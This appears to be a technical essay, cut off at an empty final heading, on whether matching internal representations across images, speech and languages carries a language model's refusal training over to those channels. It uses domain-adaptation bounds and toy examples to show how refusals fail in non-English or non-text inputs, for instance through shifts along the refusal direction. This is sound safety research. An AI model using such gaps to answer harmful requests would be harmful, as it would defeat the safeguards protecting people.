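# Can matching representations across images, speech and languages carry refusal training from one input channel to another?

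## Refusal training, input channels and what it means to match representations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for building a weapon, and to answer everything else. Most of this refusal training uses typed English, but the models also accept photographs, voice recordings and text in many other languages. Each form in which a request can reach a model is an input channel, and a refusal that holds in one channel can fail in another. Domain adaptation is the part of machine-learning theory that studies how well a rule learned on one kind of data works on another. A standard remedy from this field for such failures is to make the network's internal activity look the same whichever kind of data comes in.

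### How models learn to refuse, and why mostly in English

A model that has only learned to predict web text does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to do so afterwards, usually in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests with the replies they want, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the network to make those replies more probable.

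The second step uses comparisons or scores. Training on comparisons is known as preference training, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) provides an example. Each entry in its dataset, RefusEU, holds a harmful question, a "chosen" reply that refuses and a "rejected" reply that complies. The direct preference optimization algorithm then makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The training set has 2,889 such triples in each of 12 European languages. Because every question is harmful, the set doesn't reward a model for answering harmless ones, which it has to learn from other data. In reinforcement learning, the alternative to preference training, the model writes replies and a grader, often another model, scores them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues,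 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier models learned a boundary between requests to comply with fully and requests to refuse outright.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) counted 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024, of which 113 (78.5%) contained only English. The count excluded image and audio datasets. Developers who draw on such collections inherit the imbalance. For example, the *LLM360 K2* (2025) report, on an open 65-billion-parameter model, lists many safety datasets as English.

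*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) still describes safety data as heavily English-centric and gives practical reasons. Native speakers willing to write harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation misses the local groups, events and slurs that make a request harmful in a given place; the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds the same weakness in translated test sets. Language models also tend to refuse to translate or invent harmful requests, so refusal training makes it harder to produce safety data in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues get round this by removing the words that make a request harmful, translating the harmless template that remains, and then filling the gaps with harmful or harmless words. This produced more than a million checked prompts in 44 languages, so the shortage is easing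 for text.

Refusal training is harder to do with images and recordings than with text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) says that unsafe multimodal examples cost so much more to collect than unsafe text that models which accept images typically get little safety training of their own and rely on the safety training of the underlying text model.

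### How images, speech and other languages reach the same layers

The model turns each token of a typed request into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through the layers of a transformer, each of which updates every vector using the others. The model then computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's output. The representation of an input x, written z = g(x), is the vector of activations that the model computes from x at a chosen layer.

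A photograph has no tokens, so it must be converted into vectors that a language model can process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the usual arrangement of three parts. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small two-layer network, which most papers call a projector, compresses each two-by-two block of the grid into one vector of the length that the language model expects. The language model then processes these vectors alongside those of the typed words. The team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of material such as captioned images, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together. Papers call the first stage "alignment" because it fits vision to language, which is unrelated to the safety sense of the word. Qwen3-VL also adds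 image features directly to the first three layers of the language model, so image information continues to enter after the first layer.

Speech is handled similarly. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) lists the typical components as an audio encoder, an adapter (another name for the projector) and a language model that usually began as a text model. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes the adapter as turning low-level phonetic and acoustic detail into something "more text-like". Newer systems put all channels into one sequence. In the model described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each audio vector covers about 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second spoken request becomes about 62 vectors. The same request typed out might take a little over 30 tokens. Because the two sequences do not line up piece by piece, researchers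 compare either the average of each sequence's vectors or the vector at its last position.

Text in another language needs no separate encoder, because English and Chinese go through the same tokenizer and the same layers. The open question is whether the layers represent them alike. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs through several models of the time and measured the cosine similarity of the two representations at every layer (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). They then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, and they found the same tendency for images and audio with matching text. The result is relative, so a Chinese sentence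 can be closer to its English translation than to a random English sentence and still be far from it.

### The refusal direction

Somewhere in these vectors is the information on which the model refuses or complies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, summarised it with a very simple calculation. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the representation of each at a fixed layer and token position, averaged each group and subtracted:

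r = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ g(x′ⱼ)

Here the xᵢ are the n harmful requests, the x′ⱼ are the m harmless ones, and r is the refusal direction. Suppose representations had only two coordinates, and the harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). Then r = (4, 0). The second coordinate, which might record the length of the request, cancels out because its average is the same in both groups. A new request's score depends on how far it lies along r.

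The definition of r varies a little between papers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compute a separate r for each language. D'Incà and colleagues average only over harmful requests that the model actually refused and harmless ones that it answered. This filter changes little when the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, but when the model fails to refuse many of them, the direction can differ from one computed using every harmful request.

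Speaking of a single refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 types of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks that the model cannot do or that the user has not specified well enough.

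### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Theorems about domain adaptation concern classifiers, so applying them to refusal requires describing refusal as a classifier. We can treat the model as two parts. The first, g, turns a request x into a representation z, and the second, h, turns z into 1 (refuse) or 0 (comply). The model's decision is therefore h(g(x)).

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function. For refusal, the distribution D describes which requests arrive in a channel and how often, and the labelling function f gives the correct answer to each, refuse or comply. The source is the channel in which safety training took place, with distribution D_S and labelling function f_S. The target is the channel to which refusals should carry over,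 with D_T and f_T. The labelling functions have separate symbols because they may disagree. The error in the source, ε_S, is the probability that h(g(x)) differs from f_S(x) when x is drawn from D_S, and ε_T is the same quantity for the target. In the standard problem, the learner has labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target. A developer with English refusal data and many photographs that have not been labelled harmful or harmless is in this position.

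An error is either a missed refusal (the model answers a harmful request) or an over-refusal (it refuses a harmless one). The weight of each in ε depends on how common harmful requests are in the channel. A low rate of one is little guide to the rate of the other. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests on one of the two test sets of Neuwinger and colleagues, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts.

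### Marginal, class-conditional and paired matching

Suppose a model receives four requests for help. The two harmful ones are for help with writing a threat to a neighbour and forging a prescription, and the two harmless ones are for help with a birthday card for the neighbour and reading a prescription. Each request arrives once as typed text and once as a photograph of a handwritten note with the same words. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, the representation is a single number, and h refuses whenever that number exceeds 2.5.

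| Request | Correct answer | Typed text | Photo, unmatched | Photo, marginal matching | Photo, class-conditional matching | Photo, paired matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | refuse | 4 | −6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Forged prescription | refuse | 3 | −7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Birthday card | comply | 2 | −8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading a prescription | comply | 1 | −9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Errors | | none | 2 missed refusals | 2 missed refusals, 2 over-refusals | none | none |

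The text column has no errors. The unmatched photographs are in the right order but ten units too low, so the model answers all four.

Marginal matching makes the overall distribution of z the same in both channels, without regard to which inputs are harmful. Here it requires only that the photographs occupy positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, the one in the table gets every decision wrong. In practice, engineers often train a second network to predict from z which channel an input came from, and adjust g until the predictions fail. The method is appealing because it needs no labels from the target.

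Class-conditional matching matches the representations of harmful inputs across channels, and separately those of harmless inputs. In the example, the two harmful photographs must take positions 3 and 4, in either order, and the harmless ones 1 and 2. Four of the 24 orders qualify, and they are exactly the four without errors. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, write the condition as D_S(z | y) = D_T(z | y) for every label y. The difficulty is knowing or estimating which target inputs are harmful. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) matches only the harmful class. It fits a transformation that carries the representations of harmful queries in languages with little training data onto those of well-covered languages such as English. For everything else, it relies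 on a constraint that limits side effects on the model's general abilities.

Paired matching pulls each input towards its own counterpart, and only one of the 24 orders satisfies it exactly. It needs no labels, only pairs, which captions and translations supply in enormous numbers. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) use it in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* to train a model to bring the internal representation of an image close to that of a text with the same meaning. However, real training reduces these distances without eliminating them, and distance is an imperfect guide to whether the model refuses. A photograph of the forged-prescription note at 2.4 is only 0.6 from its typed counterpart, yet the model answers it. A photograph of the threat could land at 9, five units from its typed counterpart, and the model would still refuse it.

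Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that a constant g, which maps every input to the same point, also satisfies their condition. If all eight inputs are at position 2, every kind of matching is perfect, but the model answers both threats and birthday cards, in text as well as in photographs. Matching therefore matters only when error in the source is also low.

### What the yes-or-no picture leaves out

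Real replies sometimes fall between refusal and compliance. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the refusal boundary that Yuan and colleagues describe with a reward on the output, calculated by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Experimenters can still sort such replies into two classes by asking a grader whether the output is unsafe, or by searching it for phrases such as "I am sorry". The two methods will disagree about a harmless reply that contains no apology.

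Models that reason before answering may also decide late, while writing out their consideration of the safety policy, in which case h stands for a long, partly random process. Context also affects the decision, so x has to mean the whole conversation. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 answering one request for technical details about pyrotechnics and refusing a more bluntly worded request for the same details. Under the newer policy, a stated intention to do harm is reason to refuse even general information.

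Even the labelling rule f is open to dispute. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages to check their prompts, and the experts endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some of the over-refusal that a benchmark records is therefore disagreement about which prompts are harmless.

The most technical reservation is that a single vector from the middle of the network is not enough to serve as z. The theory requires h to depend on the request only through z, but the layers after the cut between g and h also use the vectors at all the other positions. Strictly, z would have to be the whole set of vectors at a layer, and most experiments match or measure something much smaller.

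Within these limits, the question is how large ε_T, the error on the target channel, can be when ε_S, the error on typed English, is small and g gives source and target matching representations in the marginal, class-conditional or paired sense. The target can be images, speech or another language.

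## When matched representations are enough, and when they mislead

Without labels for the photographs, a developer can measure ε_S but not ε_T. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known inequality linking the two. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from one group's email and must now serve a new user. For a refusal rule h, the inequality is

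ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two channels differ in ways the available refusal rules can detect. The best joint error λ* is the smallest total error that any single rule can reach on source and target.

### The bound and its proof

The rule h belongs to a set H of possible rules, for example all those that refuse when a weighted sum of the coordinates of z exceeds a threshold. Any two rules h and h′ in H disagree on some requests, where one refuses and the other complies. The divergence compares how common those requests are in the two channels, for whichever pair of rules makes the difference largest:

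d(S, T) = 2 max |Pr_S[h(z) ≠ h′(z)] − Pr_T[h(z) ≠ h′(z)]|

The factor 2 is a convention that makes d run from 0 to 2 and ½d from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues omit the factor, so their divergence equals ½d here.

Let h* be the rule in H with the smallest total error, so that λ* = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). Nobody has to find h*, which only serves as a stepping stone in the proof. The proof rests on a triangle inequality: wherever two yes-or-no rules disagree, any third rule must disagree with one of them. Write ε_T(h, h*) for the probability that h and h* disagree on a target request, and ε_S(h, h*) for the same probability in the source. Then:

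1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½d, because h and h* are one of the pairs over which d takes its maximum.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), by the triangle inequality on the source.

Together, these give ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where the last two terms sum to λ*. If a model errs on 2% of typed requests, ½d is 0.05, and λ* is 0.03, then it errs on at most 10% of photographs.

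The full theorem has a further term, because in practice d has to be estimated from finite samples. Getting that term below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 260 million unlabelled requests from each channel for a weighted-sum rule on 4,096 coordinates, and about 42,000 for a threshold on a single number. The bound is therefore not much use for certifying a language model, but it is useful for separating the ways transfer can fail.

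### What the terms mean for refusals

A large ε_S means that refusal training did not work even in English. A large d means that photographs fall in parts of the representation space where the text data did little to constrain the refusal rule. A large λ* means that no rule in H works well on both channels with this encoder, for instance because photographs of harmful requests have the same representations as harmless typed requests.

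The four typed and photographed requests from the previous section show how the terms trade off. Let H contain the rules that refuse whenever z exceeds some threshold. The model's threshold is still 2.5.

| Arrangement of the photographs | ε_S | ½d | λ* | Bound on ε_T | Actual ε_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched (−6 to −9) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal matching, worst order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
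| Class-conditional matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paired matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound of 1.5 for unmatched photographs is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Matching the marginal distributions lowers the bound to 1 but doubles the actual error.

λ* and d also depend on the choice of H. If H included rules that refuse in two separate ranges, one of those rules would get all eight unmatched inputs right, and λ* would fall from 0.5 to 0. But enlarging H cannot lower d, and may raise it, because there are more pairs of rules to compare. Zhao and colleagues point out that if H contains only "always refuse" and "always comply", d is 0 for any two channels, and that if H contains every possible rule, d is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

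### Training an encoder to hide the channel

Divergence is measurable without knowing which requests are harmful. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can label every source input 0 and every target input 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and read a divergence off its error. If the classifier errs at a rate e on held-out inputs, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5, which gives 0, and one that errs 5% of the time gives 1.8. (Strictly, the classifier has to be able to represent the disagreements between refusal rules. A weak one may report 0 when the channels differ.)

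Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this measurement into a training method. It uses three networks: an encoder g that produces z, a task head h that predicts the label, and a discriminator that predicts which domain z came from. For refusals, a training step would go like this:

1. The encoder processes a batch of labelled typed requests and a batch of unlabelled photographs.
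2. The refusal head predicts refuse or comply for the typed requests only, and the training program computes its loss, a measure of how wrong it was.
3. The discriminator predicts "text" or "photograph" for every input, and the program computes its loss too.
4. Each head adjusts its own weights to reduce its own loss.
5. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the refusal loss and to increase the discriminator's loss.

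The last step needs a workaround because standard software only reduces losses. Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes z forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient (the list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each weight) by a negative constant. If raising one encoder weight by a unit would raise the refusal loss by 0.3 and the discriminator's loss by 1.0, and the constant is −0.4, the encoder receives 0.3 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.1, so training increases the weight. This makes refusals on text slightly worse but makes the channel harder for the discriminator to identify.

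In the simplest test, the source was two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target was a fresh, unlabeled sample of the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the source correctly but made errors on the target, while the adversarially trained network classified both perfectly. The method also improved on earlier results in sentiment analysis and image classification, so matching can work without target labels.

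The objective, though, contains only the source error and an estimate of the divergence. Ganin and colleagues quote a version of the bound that includes the best joint error, and they note that target error can be low only if that term is low. Training doesn't measure this term because that would require target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of learning bounds and marks 16 of them, including this one, as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

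λ* depends on the encoder, so it can change during training. Zhilin Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adversarial alignment suits cases where some representation keeps the label information and discards only irrelevant differences between domains. Otherwise, alignment can reduce the divergence while raising λ*, and a developer watching the two measurable terms would see both improve.

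### Comparing the labelling rules directly

λ* is awkward to reason about, since it depends on H and mixes errors from both channels. Theorem 4.1 of Zhao and colleagues replaces it with the distance between the two labelling rules:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

For yes-or-no labels, E_S|f_S − f_T| is the share of source requests that the two labelling rules label differently, and E_T|f_S − f_T| is the same share in the target. The proof follows the one above, with a labelling rule in place of h*. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, f_S) + ε_T(f_S, f_T), and replacing ε_T(h, f_S) with ε_S(h, f_S) adds at most ½d to the bound.

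That last step is valid only if H, the set of rules over which d takes its maximum, contains the correct labelling rule f_S. The theorem as stated omits this condition. If H contained only "always comply", no two rules in H could disagree, so d would be 0. If the labelling rules were also identical across the two channels, and 1% of typed requests and 30% of photographs were harmful, then ε_S would be 0.01 and ε_T would be 0.30, and the inequality would fail. An earlier bound by Ben-David and colleagues has the same final term and avoids the problem by comparing the channels on every measurable set of inputs, but nobody can estimate the resulting divergence accurately from samples.

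They expected the difference between labelling rules to be small in practice. For refusals that is mostly reasonable as long as f_S and f_T apply to the requests themselves, because a request for help forging a prescription deserves the same answer typed or photographed. But if d compares representations, the labelling rules must also be functions of z. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) defines this induced rule as the average correct label among all inputs that the encoder maps to z. If all the typed requests at some z are harmful but only three in four of the photographed ones are, the rule is 1 for text and 0.75 for photographs, a mismatch of 0.25 at that point.

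Matching is enough when the representations have the same distribution in both channels and the induced labelling rule is the same at every z that occurs. The target error is then no higher than the source error (ε_T ≤ ε_S). Class-conditional matching ensures both conditions when the two channels have the same base rate (share of harmful requests). Marginal matching ensures only that the distributions match.

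Mehra and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which makes the condition on the labelling rule close to necessary. When the distributions match perfectly, the target error ε_T differs from the mismatch between the induced rules by at most the source error ε_S. If a model errs on 2% of text requests and the induced rules disagree on 30% of requests, its error on photographs lies between 28% and 32%, and a better refusal head for text will not help.

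### Perfect matching with a total error of one

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which matching creates this mismatch where none existed. Each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the correct answer is 1 (refuse, in our case) above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 3/2. Before matching, the rule "refuse between −½ and 3/2" makes no errors in either channel, so λ* = 0 if H includes intervals.

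The encoder g then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both channels now cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can do better than guessing. But the harmful source inputs are in the upper half of the interval and the harmful target inputs are in the lower half. At every z, one channel needs a refusal and the other needs an answer, so any rule is wrong in exactly one of them:

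ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1 for every h

A rule that refuses inputs with values above 0.5 makes no errors on the source but is always wrong on the target. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases the source error to 0.2 and reduces the target error only to 0.8. Refusing everything gives an error of 0.5 on both.

Matching leaves the bound at 1. It was 0 + 1 + 0 before, since the two intervals did not overlap, and it is 0 + 0 + 1 afterwards. The encoder has replaced a measurable divergence with a joint error that can't be measured without target labels.

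A different encoder would have worked. If it still adds 1 to source inputs but maps each target input x to 2 − x, both channels again cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the harmful inputs are now in the upper half in both. Both encoders score the same on the adversarial objective, but the target error is 0 with this encoder and 1 with the earlier one.

For refusals, a partial version of this failure is more plausible than a complete reversal. Suppose there are 100 typed requests and 100 photographs, half of each harmful, and the refusal head makes no errors on text. The encoder places 20 harmful photographs where harmless typed requests lie, and 20 harmless photographs where harmful typed requests lie. The overall distributions still match exactly, but the model answers 20 of the 50 harmful photographs and refuses 20 of the 50 harmless ones, an error rate of 40%. This could happen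 if the encoder matched photographs to text by a property that has little to do with harm, such as length or politeness of wording.

The theorems do not establish how likely this is in practice. Mehra and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the data, using clouds of points in a plane that a linear encoder projects onto a line. In one arrangement, the best encoder matches the right classes. In another, the target labels are reversed but the unlabelled data are unchanged, so the encoder is the same and every target decision is wrong. In the last, two solutions fit the training objective equally well but only one classifies the target correctly, and nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes them. This last case seems closest to the refusal problem, where the correct answers rarely change with the channel but the encoder has many ways to fit one distribution onto another. In some of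 their tests on standard image datasets, corrupted examples equal to 10% of the source data made the methods align the wrong classes, and target accuracy fell almost to zero.

### What paired data adds

In the interval example, paired matching penalises the wrong encoder, which is the one that subtracts 1. Suppose the photographed counterpart of the typed request at −0.3 is at 1.3, and both are harmful. The text is encoded as 0.7, but the encoder that subtracts 1 sends the photograph to 0.3, a distance of 0.4. The average distance over all such pairs is 0.5. With the encoder that maps x to 2 − x, every distance is 0.

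There is a simple guarantee for this case. Draw a photograph together with its typed counterpart. If the model's decision on the photograph is wrong, then at least one of these must be true: the model decides differently on the two members of the pair, it is wrong about the text, or the correct answers to the two differ. Therefore

error on photographs ≤ error on their typed counterparts + share of pairs with different decisions + share of pairs with different correct answers

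If the three terms are 2%, 3% and 5%, the error on photographs is at most 10%. The bound has no term for divergence or best joint error because the argument considers each request separately and doesn't compare whole distributions.

The terms also show where paired matching can go wrong. The text error has to be measured on the text counterparts, and if these are captions such as "a dog on a beach", a low error on typed requests may not carry over to them. The model's decisions can differ between two paired inputs even when their representations are close, as they did for the forged-prescription note at 2.4. The correct answers also differ when a caption leaves out what makes the picture harmful.

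The pairs also need to include harmful inputs, because paired matching on harmless photographs alone places no constraint on harmful ones. Adding marginal matching would help if harmful inputs made up the same share of the photographs and the text. Once the harmless photographs matched harmless text, the overall distributions could match only if the harmful photographs matched harmful text. This no longer works when the shares differ, and Zhao and colleagues prove that perfect marginal matching then forces errors.

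### Why neither small divergence nor small joint error is enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid these failures in general, however it uses the unlabelled photographs. Their results cover every algorithm that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and they hold even when a single labelling rule is correct in both domains. Under that assumption, neither a small divergence nor a small best joint error alone guarantees success.

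One of their examples shows that a small divergence can occur with a large joint error. In a version adapted to refusals, harmless typed requests and harmful photographs alternate along a line, starting with a typed request, and H contains the rules that refuse everything above a threshold. With 1,000 of each, any stretch of the line contains almost equal shares of the two channels, so ½d is only 0.001. A single labelling rule can be correct for both channels because no text and photograph share a position. But no threshold comes close to expressing that rule, and λ* is 0.999. A richer H would not solve the problem. If all the photographs were harmless, the learner would still see the same labelled texts and unlabelled photographs. It must give the same answers in both cases, and its error rates on the photographs add up to 1 across the two, so it errs on at least half the photographs in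 one of them.

The reverse case uses the unmatched photographs at −6 to −9 again, but H now includes rules that refuse in two separate ranges. The harmful photographs could be those at −6 and −7 or those at −8 and −9. Either way, some rule in H gets everything right, so λ* is 0, but the typed requests at 1 to 4 don't show which rule it is. Zhilin Zhao makes the general argument that wherever the target has inputs and the source has none, two opposite labelling rules fit the source data equally well, so no learner that relies on the source can do well under both.

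This lack of overlap also rules out the classical alternative to matching, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble target ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that each weight is how likely an input is in the target divided by how likely it is in the source, so the method does not apply where the source fails to cover the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that reweighting can help greatly in one task and do serious damage in another, even when the learner cannot tell the two apart. Matching creates the missing overlap, but it can align the wrong inputs with each other.

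These are worst-case results. Nobody chooses the labels of real photographs to make learning fail, and a model that already understands pictures starts from a much better position than the one in the theorems. Still, some information has to come from outside the unlabelled data, such as pairs, a justified belief about the encoder, or a few target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculated how much target labels help. If training minimises a weighted average of the source and target errors, with weight α on the target, that average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ*). When ½d + λ* is 0.5, setting α to 0.8 cuts the possible discrepancy to 0.1. However, a high α also makes the result more sensitive to noise when there are few labelled photographs.

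### Refusal along a single direction

So far H has been fairly abstract. Suppose that the model refuses whenever the projection of z on the refusal direction r, which we can write s = r·z, exceeds a threshold t. Two such rules, with thresholds t₁ and t₂, disagree exactly when s lies between t₁ and t₂. This is the same setting as in the examples of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, where the disagreements between threshold rules are intervals. The divergence is then

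½d = max over intervals I of |Pr_S(s ∈ I) − Pr_T(s ∈ I)|

Only the distribution of s matters, so the 4,096-number vectors for text and photographs can differ in every direction at right angles to r without affecting the result.

Average cosine similarity combines all directions, so it can be high when refusal fails to transfer and low when it succeeds. For example, suppose each representation has three coordinates, the last is the projection on r, and the model refuses when that projection exceeds 2. The model refuses a harmful typed request at (20, 0, 3). It answers a photograph of the same request at (20, 0, 1), even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995. If the photograph were instead at (0, 20, 3), the model would refuse it, even though the similarity would be only 0.02. The refusal coordinate alone determines the decision, but it hardly affects the cosine because it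 accounts for only about 2% of the typed request's squared length.

A discriminator trained on the whole of z can mislead in the same way. It may separate photographs from text almost perfectly, which suggests a divergence near 2, even though the divergence that matters for refusal is close to 0. Training the encoder until that discriminator fails would then remove channel information that doesn't harm refusals and may help the model describe the picture.

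Matching along r is enough when harmful requests are equally common in both channels and the projections differ only by a uniform shift. For example, the projections of typed requests might follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. With a refusal threshold of 2, the model misses 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. If photographs have the same pattern shifted down by 1.5, the model misses 31% of harmful photographs and refuses almost no harmless ones. Harmful and harmless photographs are still as well separated as typed requests, but the threshold is in the wrong place for them. Adding 1.5 to every photograph's projection matches the distributions and restores both error rates to 2.3%, without using labels.

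Matched distributions of s do not show that this proviso holds. The overall curve would look the same if the harmful photographs made up the lower hump and the harmless ones the upper hump. Ruling out such a swap requires labeling at least a sample of photographs and plotting the projections of harmful and harmless ones separately. Real refusal may also depend on several directions, in which case the joint distribution along all of them matters.

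## When one channel contains more harmful requests than the other

Datasets for refusal training often contain a much larger share of harmful requests than everyday use does. Every question in RefusEU, the preference dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues, is harmful, while most photographs that people send to an assistant are presumably harmless. Marginal matching gives the two channels the same distribution of representations even when their base rates (shares of harmful requests) differ. Some errors are then unavoidable, no matter how good the encoder is or how much data the developer has.

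### Why the errors must add up to the gap

Write p_S for the base rate in the source and p_T for the base rate in the target. The decision h(z) depends on a request only through z, so if z has the same distribution in both channels, the model refuses the same share q of requests in both. The rest is counting:

1. In the source, the refused requests are the harmful ones, minus the missed refusals, plus the over-refusals. Only errors can make q differ from p_S, so ε_S ≥ |q − p_S|.
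2. For the same reason, ε_T ≥ |q − p_T|.
3. Wherever q lies, its distances from p_S and p_T add up to at least the distance between p_S and p_T.

Therefore

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T|

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this inequality for decisions about people. In their version, two demographic groups replace the two channels, and equal rates of positive decisions replace equal refusal rates.

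Suppose 50% of the text requests in training are harmful but only 5% of the image requests are. After perfect marginal matching, the error rates on text and images sum to at least 0.45. If the model makes no errors on text, it refuses half of the text requests and therefore half of the image requests. Of 1,000 image requests, 950 are harmless and the model refuses 500, so it refuses at least 450 harmless ones, or 47% of them.

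Lowering the refusal rate moves the errors to text. The table gives the smallest possible error rates for several values of q.

| Share refused in both channels | Harmful text requests answered | Harmless images refused | ε_S + ε_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 47% | 0.45 |
| 35% | 30% | 32% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 60% | 16% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 90% | 0% | 0.45 |

Ordinary training leads towards the first row because the developer has labels only for text and minimises the error there, so the model refuses far too many images. If the base rates were reversed, with 5% of text requests and 50% of image requests harmful, a model with no errors on text would refuse only 5% of the images and answer at least 90% of the harmful ones. The errors would still sum to 0.45, but the failure would now be a safety problem.

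The relevant base rates are those in the two datasets the developer matches, which may differ from the rates after release. The inequality holds for every refusal rule h, so enlarging the set of rules doesn't help. The best joint error λ* in the Ben-David bound is therefore at least 0.45 after perfect matching. When the base rates are equal, the lower bound is zero, but matching can still fail completely, as in the interval example.

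### Partial matching

Training rarely matches two distributions exactly. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any one set of representations, and it runs from 0 to 1. The representations that the model refuses form one such set. If the distance is at most τ, the refusal rates in the two channels therefore differ by at most τ, and the bound becomes

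ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T| − τ

With τ = 0.1, the errors in the example sum to at least 0.35, and a model that is perfect on text refuses at least 37% of harmless images. A model can avoid all errors only if the distance is at least 0.45. The best possible discriminator, shown equal numbers of texts and images, would then identify the channel correctly at least 72.5% of the time, because (1 + 0.45)/2 = 0.725. Adversarial training is meant to reduce this accuracy to 50%, but once it falls below 72.5%, any model must make some errors.

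Zhao and Gordon also give a version that replaces τ with the difference between the two rates of positive decisions. Two channels can therefore have very different representations and still incur the full penalty if the model refuses equally often in both. The difference in base rates also affects corrections along the refusal direction. In the earlier example with bell curves, the projections centred on 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, and the threshold was 2. Suppose that images already follow this pattern and need no correction. With base rates of 50% for text and 5% for images, the average projection is 2.0 for text and 0.2 for images. If a developer adds 1.8 to every image's projection to remove this difference, over-refusal on images rises from 2.3% to 42%.

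### An earlier and looser bound

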